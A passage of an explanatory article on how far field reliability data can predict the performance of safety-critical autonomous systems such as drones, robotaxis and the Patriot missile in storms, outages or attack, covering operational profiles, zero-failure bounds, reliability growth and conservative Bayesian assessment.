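# Predicting how safety-critical autonomous systems perform in hostile and degraded conditions from field reliability data

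## How systems fail after deployment and how reliability is measured

A safety-critical system is one whose malfunction can injure people, damage the environment or cause another catastrophe. The US National Academies study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives flight controls, train brakes, reactor shutdown systems and missile guidance as examples. Safety-critical autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, drones and guided weapons, sense their surroundings and act with little moment-to-moment human control. Once these systems are in service, their operators collect field reliability data, which record the hours or miles run and the failures that occurred.

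Such records are a good guide to next year's performance if conditions stay similar. It is much less clear what several years of good service imply about performance in a storm, blackout or attack, when sensors are impaired, supporting services are unavailable, or an opponent is trying to make the system fail. That depends on why systems fail and what a reliability figure measures.

Engineers distinguish faults from failures. A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its users require. A fault is a defect in hardware, software, a learned model or a procedure that can cause a failure under some conditions. A fault can remain in a system for decades without causing a failure if the conditions that trigger it never arise.

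### Where failures come from

Hardware wears out and breaks. External disturbances, such as electromagnetic fields and alpha particles, can also disrupt a working circuit, as Butler and Finelli note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Field data are best suited to predicting hardware failures because a large fleet contains many copies of the same part. If heat, vibration and load stay about the same, the number that broke last year is a fair estimate of the number that will break this year.

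Software does not age in this way. Its faults are present from the start but cause no failure until a particular input triggers them. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that a program that has failed once on a given input will fail on it every time until someone repairs the fault. Nobody knows when that input will next occur, so the timing of software failures is a matter of probability even though the fault is always present. Such an input occurred on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. Arnold (1996), in *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, describes how the software was converting a number related to horizontal velocity to a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The conversion failed, the rocket lost its guidance, and it broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

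Edward Adams found that about a third of the faults in nine large IBM software products each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calculates that removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures per year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. The number of known bugs is therefore a poor measure of reliability. The 5,000-year figure is also an average over how people used those products at the time, and a different pattern of use could trigger the same fault every week.

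Failures in learned components are harder to locate. In supervised learning, engineers give a program many labelled examples, such as images marked "pedestrian", and the program fits a mapping from input to label. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so engineers can't inspect it to see where it stops working. The program may do well on images similar to its training examples but badly on a figure half hidden by snow, even though no line of code is wrong. Accuracy can fall short of safety requirements even in familiar conditions. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, committee chair George Pappas remarked that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, whereas designers of safety-critical systems would like an error rate of 10⁻⁹.

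A system can also work exactly as designed and still be unable to handle a situation safely. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers such cases. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi responded wrongly to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, even though its sensing worked. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the company filed with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected the water, slowed down and drove on.

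Other failures come from the machine's operators, its software updates and the services it shares with other machines. A human controller can lose track of the situation and take the wrong action. An update can make a previously harmless feature dangerous, as happened with Waymo's cars and school buses in 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts the behaviour of other road users. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software then sometimes wrongly judged that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove off while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the miles they had driven before the release were no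 evidence about the new behaviour.

An overloaded shared service can stop many working vehicles at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote human assistant for confirmation and waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable difficulty in the first hours after noon. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 vehicles operating in the area logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Over 96 percent of these stops ended with the car continuing on its own, and some were unrelated to dark signals.

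Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the same fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The confirmation routine had also worked during smaller outages. No individual car had to break for the service to fail. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components or vehicles fail together because they share a weakness or a condition. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street might mean freeing particular cars first. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the road-safety regulator, said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that remote operations need a backup.

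### Rates, demands and operating conditions

The usual measure for a system that runs continuously is the failure rate, the number of failures divided by the hours or miles of operation. When the rate is constant, its reciprocal is the mean time between failures. If ten drones fly 1,000 hours each and fail five times in total, the failure rate is 0.0005 per hour and the mean time between failures is 2,000 hours. At a constant rate, only about 37 percent of such drones would fly 2,000 hours without a failure, though people easily misread the mean time between failures as a lifespan.

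Other systems act only when called on. A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly, such as a trip, a crossing or a shot. The reliability of these systems is measured by the probability of failure per demand, which is the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn from a stated set of conditions. In Littlewood's examples of the two measures, the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, whereas a requirement for aircraft flight control might be 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

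Butler and Finelli show how to convert the probability of failure per input into the probability of failure over a period of operation. If every input independently has the same probability *q* of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is close to 1 − e^(−*nq*) for small *q*. A flight-control computer that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. If the chance of failure over the whole flight may not exceed 10⁻⁹, then *q* may not exceed 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is far too low for any practical test to confirm by counting failures. The conversion also assumes that *q* stays the same from one input to the next, which is seldom true outside a laboratory because some inputs are much harder than others.

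A reliability figure needs a description of how the system is used. An operational profile lists the conditions a system meets and how often it meets each. Two people can run the same program and see very different reliability, because one often enters the inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does. Littlewood wrote in 2000 that what engineers loosely call a product's reliability is its reliability in a particular environment, and that no method then available could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

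An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the designers intend an automated system, such as road types, weather and speeds. Unlike an operational profile, it doesn't specify how often each condition occurs. Two taxi fleets with the same design domain can have quite different operational profiles if one works in Phoenix and the other in San Francisco. The domain matters to safety because the argument that a system is safe usually assumes, as the National Academies put it, an environment similar to the one its designers considered.

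Operators can narrow the operating domain when conditions worsen. On the day of the flooded-road incident, Waymo barred its cars from more places and times with a raised risk of flooding on fast roads. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company halted its San Francisco Bay Area service for a day in November 2026 after several of its taxis stalled in heavy rain, then stopped again the following Monday ahead of forecast storms. Such withdrawals protect people, but the operator collects no data on the weather its cars avoid, so a clean record afterwards does not show that the cars have become better at handling floods.

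### How reliability changes while the system stays the same

All of this fits into one short formula. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of demands that occur in condition *i*, and *q*ᵢ the probability that the system fails on a demand in that condition. The overall probability of failure per demand is

*Q* = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*q*ₙ,

or, more compactly, *Q* = Σ *p*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ. The shares must add up to 1. Zhao writes the same sum over individual demands, adding up the frequencies of those on which the system fails. Assessors usually group demands into conditions first. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* does so for ordinary software, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) for teams of language-model agents.

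Take a delivery drone that meets two conditions, calm weather and strong gusts. In calm weather it fails on one trip in 100,000, in gusts on one trip in 100. (The numbers are invented.) In an ordinary year, gusts affect one trip in 1,000:

*Q* = 0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00002, or two failures in 100,000 trips.

In a stormy week, gusts affect three trips in ten:

*Q* = 0.7 × 0.00001 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.003, or three failures in 1,000 trips.

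The failure probability has risen about 150-fold, although the drone itself has not changed. Its good record was accurate for the year it covered, but only about 100 of 100,000 ordinary trips would have been in gusts. There is a better than one-in-three chance that none of those 100 trips ended in failure. An operator who saw no gust-related failures that year could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the drone was safe in wind.

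The formula's accuracy depends on its list of conditions. Each *q*ᵢ is an average over a range of cases, since "gusts" covers everything from a stiff breeze to a gale, and it stays constant only if the mix of cases does. *More Agents, More Reliable?* therefore asks assessors to choose groups whose members are similar in difficulty, which is hard to do on public roads. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues that nobody can fully characterise the distribution of inputs within the design domain of a system as complex as a driverless car, so every measured failure rate is an approximation that is sensitive to how often critical events happen to occur in the data.

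Storms and power cuts are degraded conditions, in which sensors, communications, power, weather or supporting services are worse than normal without anyone intending it. In the formula, *p*ᵢ shifts by accident towards conditions with a high *q*ᵢ. An operator that has data from those conditions and can forecast the shift can recalculate the sum with new weights. This can go wrong if *q* changes along with *p*, as it did in the San Francisco blackout. Dark signals were on Waymo's list, and its cars handled them well while requests for help were few. As more cars asked for help at once, each became more likely to get stuck. A careful list would have separated dark signals with an assistant free from dark signals with a queue of other cars waiting, but the smaller outages had provided little experience of the latter.

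An opponent changes the problem more deeply by choosing *p*ᵢ. If an enemy can produce the equivalent of strong gusts whenever a drone approaches, the drone's average over a year of weather no longer applies. *Q* then rises to 0.01, which is the failure probability of the worst condition on the list and 500 times the ordinary figure. Armies can make this kind of choice with electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to block or deceive an opponent's navigation, sensing and communications. An adaptive adversary also observes the system, looks for conditions that make it fail, and changes method once engineers have repaired it. Past frequencies are then a poor guide to future ones, because the opponent has a reason to depart from them.

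The list omits unforeseen conditions. Suppose that one demand in 1,000 falls outside every condition the assessor thought of. The system might handle all of these demands or none, so they could add anything from zero to 0.001 to *Q*. For the drone, the upper end is 50 times its entire ordinary failure probability. Naming a condition helps planners, but it does not supply the missing *q*ᵢ. People in San Francisco expect an earthquake, for example, but no driverless fleet there has a record of operating through a major one. After the blackout, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said that regulators should now demand some proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake.

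### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from when the computer started, and the software multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact finite form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the computer's 24-bit registers stored a value that was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths. Arnold multiplies that count by the error in the stored value to get a clock error of 0.34 seconds.

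A third of a second matters because of how the radar followed a target. Once it had detected something like a Scud, the computer used the target's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. It then processed only the radar returns from that region, called the range gate. A wrong time put the gate in the wrong place, by a distance that grew with the target's speed and with the hours since the last restart. GAO tabulated the effect:

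| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system lost its target once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100, so its gate was off by about five times that amount. (The distances imply a target moving at some 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud, the final shift would be nearer 575 metres, still well outside the gate.)

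The fault had not appeared earlier because the system had run for only short periods. The Army had designed the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. The Army expected each battery to move often and operate for only a few hours at one site, and every restart reset the clock to zero. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions and ran for days, against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

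The program had also changed. Robert Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, was puzzled by the official explanation, since tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and an error common to both should cancel when the computer subtracts one time from the other. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* reports that, according to further inquiries, one of the modifications made to cope with fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate time conversion. The program needed this conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers had not inserted it in all of them. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the whole accumulated error went into the result. On this account, decades of flawless service with the original software would have been no evidence about the version at Dhahran, however long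 the batteries had run.

In the formula, the condition that mattered was time since restart. For runs beyond 20 hours, *q* was close to 1. In the use the designers intended, *p* was close to 0, but the war raised it. Although this happened in combat, the shift was accidental, since nothing in GAO's account suggests that Iraq knew of the fault or timed its attack to exploit it. A failure rate per hour would have hidden the danger, because 25 four-hour sessions and one 100-hour session both add 100 hours to the record, but in the long session the battery cannot track a Scud for roughly the last 80 hours.

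The Army was warned about the error two weeks before the attack. US commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their batteries because they feared an unexpected shutdown, but Israeli forces used them, and on 11 February they reported that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous running. American officials thought such long runs were unusual, but they wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have removed the error. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

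Counting failures among batteries that ran for eight hours would have missed the clock error, since a 20 percent shift is too small to lose the target. The Israeli recordings were more useful because they captured the error while it was still harmless. The error grew in proportion to running time, so a 20 percent shift at eight hours implied a 50 percent shift at 20 hours. GAO made that calculation after the war and found that Army officials had not used the Israeli data to make it before the attack.

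## What failure-free operation can prove when conditions stay the same

The Patriot's short runs did not show how it would perform over 100 hours. A failure-free record also has limits when conditions stay exactly the same, and simple arithmetic is enough to calculate them.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a delivery drone has made *N* trips without a failure. If every trip has the same failure probability *q*, and the outcome of one trip does not affect another, the chance of such a record is (1 − *q*)ᴺ. A drone with a high *q* would be unlikely to achieve it. An assessor therefore picks a small number *α* and finds the value of *q* at which the record would have only that chance of occurring:

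(1 − *q*)ᴺ = *α*, so *q* = 1 − *α*^(1/*N*).

For small *q* this is very close to −ln(*α*)/*N*. At 95 percent confidence, *α* is 0.05 and −ln(*α*) is about 3, so the upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/*N*. After 1,000 failure-free trips, the assessor can claim with 95 percent confidence that the drone's probability of failure per trip is no more than about 3 in 1,000. At 99 percent confidence the limit is about 4.6/*N*. A single failure among the 1,000 trips would raise the 95 percent limit from 3 to about 4.7 in 1,000.

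This limit is a 95 percent confidence bound, so a drone that is worse than the bound has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. The chance that a drone which passes is good can be much lower than 95 percent, because it also depends on how many of the designs tested are good. Suppose manufacturers submit 100 designs, of which ten are perfect and 90 are slightly worse than the bound. All ten perfect designs pass, and so do about four or five of the others, so nearly a third of the designs that pass are bad.

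### Targets that no test can reach

The formula requires a manageable amount of testing for modest targets, but far more for aircraft. If a flight-control computer may fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, its mean time between failures must be about 10¹⁰ hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They added that such equipment usually costs too much to test more than ten copies. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the computer meets the target would take even longer. The 3/*N* rule requires 3 × 10¹⁰ failure-free hours, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies running.

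The same kind of aviation requirement led Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, to examine what evidence engineers could offer besides failure-free testing. They considered forecasts from past repairs, calculations based on redundant components, and arguments from good engineering practice. None of these methods could show that a system met the strictest requirements. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these often still fell short by several orders of magnitude. Society could then keep such systems out of service, accept them with limited confidence, or set a less strict requirement and defend it openly as an acceptable risk.

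The target for road vehicles is less extreme, since human drivers are far less reliable than flight computers are supposed to be. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat American drivers' 2013 record. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

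| What the test must show, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the benchmark, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
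| Rate 20 percent better than the benchmark, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The top left figure is the zero-failure bound again, 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or 275 million miles. The figures below it are much larger because they depend on observing actual failures. Estimating a death rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, which take longer to accumulate the safer the cars are. Small improvements are the hardest to prove. Showing that driverless cars had a death rate 5 percent below the human one would take 215 billion miles.

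These mileages still hold, but the waiting times are out of date because they assume 100 cars, a larger fleet than any Kalra and Paddock knew of in 2016. At the same pace, the 3,067 vehicles in Waymo's school-bus recall would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 11 billion in about 17 years. The benchmark also changes over time. The US traffic death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 figure, so a car that matched the drivers of one year might not match those of a later year.

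### Counting on repairs

All of these calculations assume the system stays fixed, but engineers repair faults as failures reveal them. If they restart the count after each repair, they discard most of what they have learned. Reliability growth models are meant to use the whole history. Analysts fit a curve to the improvement in the time between failures and use it to estimate the failure rate after the latest repair, without waiting to observe it.

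Butler and Finelli applied this extrapolation to a program from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. Over six successive faults, its probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.00077. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the six values implied that each repair cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. On that line, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach Butler and Finelli's flight-control target of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at ten inputs a second it would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

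Even this is optimistic, because the line implies a fall of about 75 percent with each repair, whereas the last three falls in the data were 19, 44 and 35 percent. The final value was roughly three times higher than the line predicts. But a perfect fit would not help much, because someone would still have to wait for the rare faults to appear.

Growth models are more useful over short periods. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted several of them to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, when control passes from the car to a human test driver. They corrected the forecasts for past errors and concluded that the models could help companies plan their testing.

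Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that disengagement trends are not enough to decide whether a car is safe. Disengagements depend partly on the human driver, who may step in needlessly or, as the car improves, stop paying attention and miss a real danger. The latest release may also be worse than the one before it, even if disengagements have fallen over many releases, and the forecast will not change until the next failure. The Waymo release behind the school-bus recall is an example of a release that was worse.

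Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), avoid extrapolating a trend. They ask how bad a program could still be after it has run for a time *t*, with engineers repairing every fault that has caused a failure. Take one fault that causes failures at a rate *λ*. The chance that it has stayed hidden for the whole of *t* is e^(−*λt*), so on average it contributes *λ*e^(−*λt*) to the failure rate from then on. If *λ* is high, engineers have almost certainly found the fault already. If *λ* is very low, the fault may still be there but hardly ever matters. The worst case lies in between, at *λ* = 1/*t*, where the contribution is 1/(e × *t*), with e ≈ 2.718. For a program that started with *N* faults, the expected failure rate is therefore

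*λ*(*t*) ≤ *N*/(e × *t*).

Suppose a drone's software starts with 100 faults. After the fleet has flown 10,000 hours, the bound is 0.0037 failures per hour, or one in about 270 hours. After a million hours, it is one in about 27,000 hours. Calculating the bound doesn't require knowing how often each fault causes a failure, or even how many failures have occurred. But the bound falls only in inverse proportion to *t*, so the fleet would have to fly 37 billion hours to reach the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and 370 million even if the software had started with a single fault.

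The derivation assumes that engineers find and correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure, that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged, and that each fault's rate stays constant. If they typically need five failures to trace a fault, the bound is five times higher. Engineers have to estimate *N* from other evidence, such as the number of faults per line of code in similar software. *N* is hard to define for a neural network, because its errors don't have separate locations that someone could count.

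The bound tends to be pessimistic for ordinary software because it is calculated as if every fault had the worst possible rate at the moment of assessment. If the rates were spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the program would do about four times better than the bound. Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with failure data from laboratory programs, other software projects and telephone exchanges. Most of the observations met the bound, and the exchanges sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than the bound's minimum.

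### What the assessor knew before the test

The zero-failure bound also leaves out everything the assessor knew about the system before the test. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, a distribution that assigns a probability to each value of *q* before the test. After the test, the assessor multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that *q* would have produced the observed record, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

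Choosing the prior is difficult. If a test produces many failures, the data soon outweigh the prior, but if there are none, its exact shape can decide the answer, and few people could justify a whole curve. Even a uniform prior, which treats every value of *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, assumes more than it appears to, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. With that prior, it takes 4,602 failure-free demands to claim a 99 percent chance of getting through the next 46 without failure. They then kept only three facts from the uniform prior: the probabilities that *q* is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. Under the least favourable prior that fits those facts, the same claim takes 46,861 demands, about 42,000 more, because the rest of the uniform prior's shape is no longer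 assumed.

Conservative Bayesian inference makes a method of this search for the least favourable prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the mathematics then finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with them could give. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues ask for three things:

- An engineering goal *ε*, meaning the death rate the developers set out to achieve. In their example it is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, 100 times better than human drivers.
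- The probability *θ* that the car already meets this goal before it goes on public roads. Evidence for it might come from simulation, from the history of similar systems, or from checks on a simple backup that can bring the car to a safe stop without using machine learning.
- A floor below which the rate cannot go, because a tyre or an engine can always fail. They set it at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile.

Suppose the company wants to claim that its car is at least as safe as a human driver, whose rate is *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and that nobody has died during testing. Zhao and colleagues prove that the least favourable prior has just two points. It puts the probability *θ* on a car that only just meets the goal, and all the remaining doubt, 1 − *θ*, on a car that only just fails the claim. Among cars that fail the claim, that one is the hardest to catch by driving. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor's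 confidence in the claim is at least

*C* = *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

With *θ* = 0.9, confidence reaches 95 percent after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With *θ* = 0.1 it takes 476 million. The formula also gives 273 million for *θ* = 0.5, and for *θ* = 0.95 no driving at all, since the assessor was confident enough at the start. (The two kinds of 95 percent have different meanings. Kalra and Paddock's describes how often a bad car would pass, and this one how strongly the assessor believes the claim.)

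So most of the reduction in required miles comes from the prior belief, and the shorter road test is weaker evidence. A car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver has a 5 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, but a 47 percent chance of covering 69 million. The method prevents assessors from assuming more than they have stated, but it does not correct a prior belief that is wrong. If an assessor sets *θ* at 0.9 when the evidence justifies only 0.1, the formula returns 95 percent confidence after 69 million miles without a death, when it should return 19 percent.

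A death during testing greatly increases the mileage this method requires. For the same claim with *θ* = 0.9, the theorem behind the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles after one death, more than 20 times as many as without it. The increase comes from the floor, which has no effect until a death occurs. The assessor has said that the car probably meets the goal, but not by how much, so the least favourable prior now assumes that a car meeting the goal is nearly perfect. A death would be very unlikely if the car were nearly perfect, and much more likely if it were slightly worse than a human driver.

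If an assessor has said only that the car probably meets the goal, no amount of driving can support a stricter claim. A prior that is least favourable for one question, such as whether the rate is below *p*, is not least favourable for another, such as what the average rate is. Zhao and colleagues found that using it for the wrong question always makes the answer too optimistic.

### When one trip resembles the next

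The expression (1 − *q*)ᴺ multiplies the chances of success on separate demands, which is correct only if the demands are independent. Real failures often cluster. Ten drone trips on the same afternoon share the same wind, and a car that drives round one block all day keeps meeting the same junctions. A thousand such trips may contain much less information than a thousand independent ones.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model by the statistician Jerome Klotz to describe this. The model adds one number to *q*: the probability *r* that a failure is followed immediately by another. If *r* equals *q*, demands are independent. If *r* is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. The chance of *n* successes in a row becomes

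(1 − *q*) × [1 − (1 − *r*)*q*/(1 − *q*)]ⁿ⁻¹.

A system that fails on one demand in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests if the demands are independent. If *r* is 0.9, so that failures come in runs of ten on average, the chance is 74 percent. If *r* is 1, every outcome repeats the first, so a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ passes any number of tests with a probability of 0.9999.

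An assessor will rarely know *r*, but may think independence is likely without being certain. Salako and Zhao let the assessor assign a probability to this doubt, then look for the least favourable way of distributing it. In one example the target is 10⁻⁴, and the assessor gives a 5 percent chance to positive correlation and another 5 percent to negative correlation, in which successes and failures tend to alternate. As failure-free tests accumulate, confidence at first rises almost as it would if demands were independent, then rises more slowly, peaks, and falls towards zero.

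More success can reduce confidence that a system meets its reliability target. A system that meets the target with a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ has less than a 1 percent chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, while a worse system whose outcomes all repeat the first is almost certain to pass them. As the perfect record grows longer, the worse system becomes a more likely explanation for it. In practice, such repetition would mean that the tests were all too easy in the same way, or that the program checking the answers was missing failures. Doubt about negative correlation had no visible effect, because a system that alternates between success and failure is unlikely to produce an unbroken run of successes.

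The fall to zero is a worst case that depends on the prior and on the assessor being unable to rule out total correlation. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that the gap shrinks a great deal if the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults, since a fault-free program would explain a failure-free record just as well.

### Where counting failures does work

Independence between demands is easiest to defend for a system that acts rarely and returns to the same starting state each time. The standard example is a nuclear reactor's protection system, which also has a more modest target. Demonstrating Sizewell B's software target of one failure in 1,000 demands (10⁻³) takes about 3,000 failure-free tests at 95 percent confidence, or 4,600 at 99 percent. The whole protection system had a target of 10⁻⁷, to be met by combining the software with a separate hardwired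 system whose target was 10⁻⁴. The combined failure probability equals the product of the two only if the systems fail independently, which laboratory experiments give reason to doubt.

Butler and Finelli conceded that testing takes less time when software rarely receives inputs. They assumed a computer that could run each test in a tenth of a second and calculated the time needed to check a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours of operation. Testing would take 1.14 million years for software that receives ten inputs a second, 1.3 years for one input a day, and 16 days for one a month. But slower systems usually do more work on each input, so each test takes longer, and a flight-control computer can't be slowed down to make testing easier.

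Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, that engineers should quantify software reliability wherever they can, because leaving it out distorts other decisions. For example, suppose an accident happens if a software component and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The backup fails with a probability of 10⁻² and the third part with a probability of 10⁻⁵. If engineers treat the software as practically perfect, they will focus on improving the third part. But if the software actually fails with a probability of 10⁻², it and its backup fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁴, assuming independence, so engineers should focus on that pair instead.

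Ashmore also shows that running millions of tests is now practical. Demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ at 99 percent confidence takes 4.61 million tests. A simple set-up on ordinary hardware ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so 32 cores would finish in less than ten minutes. Some programs are small enough for engineers to test every possible input. Ashmore's example takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, which make about 134 million combinations, few enough to test in well under a day. Exhaustive testing needs no statistics or operational profile, because a program that is correct on every input stays correct however often each input occurs. But exhaustive testing is not feasible for a system that takes camera images as input, since even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values.

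The argument is much weaker for systems that run continuously, which would need 4.61 million hours without failure, a figure Ashmore admits is at the edge of plausibility. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers allow far more simulated tests, but point out that confidence then depends on whether the test equipment is faithful and whether the program that judges the answers is right. They write that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, and they reject a common reading of the 1993 paper that sets this limit at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Some targets are still plainly out of reach. The proposed British version of the EPR reactor required a protection system that fails on no more than one demand in a billion, 100 times stricter than the requirement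 for Sizewell B.

### The same operational profile

Every method here except exhaustive testing requires past and future demands to come from the same operational profile. In the zero-failure bound, *q* is an average over the conditions in which the system ran. In conservative Bayesian inference, the belief *θ* must be about the roads the car will drive on, so evidence from simulated dry roads cannot justify it for snowy roads.

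Bishop and Bloomfield's bound assumes that each fault causes failures at a constant rate. When a program enters a new mode of use, it has no running time in that mode, so the calculation starts again for the faults that only that mode can trigger. For example, the time between failures in the telephone exchanges sometimes dropped after long service, apparently because newly installed exchanges had different configurations or patterns of use and set off faults that the older ones had never triggered.

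After 3,000 failure-free trips, the operator of the drone from the previous section can claim with 95 percent confidence that the drone fails on no more than one trip in 1,000. If gusts affect one trip in 1,000, about three of those trips were gusty. By the same formula, with *N* = 3, the operator can claim at the same confidence level only that the drone fails on no more than 63 percent of gusty trips.

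## What happens to the statistics when conditions change

The software that brought down the first Ariane 5 had worked well on the older Ariane 4. It ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement and sends the results to the main computer. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry's report, describes the system as practically the same on both rockets, particularly in its software.

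The number that grew too large came from a routine that aligns the unit's sensors before launch and serves no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Arianes, engineers let the routine run into the flight so that, if a hold stopped the countdown in its last seconds, they could restart the countdown without a fresh alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the developers kept it, presumably, Lions writes, because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

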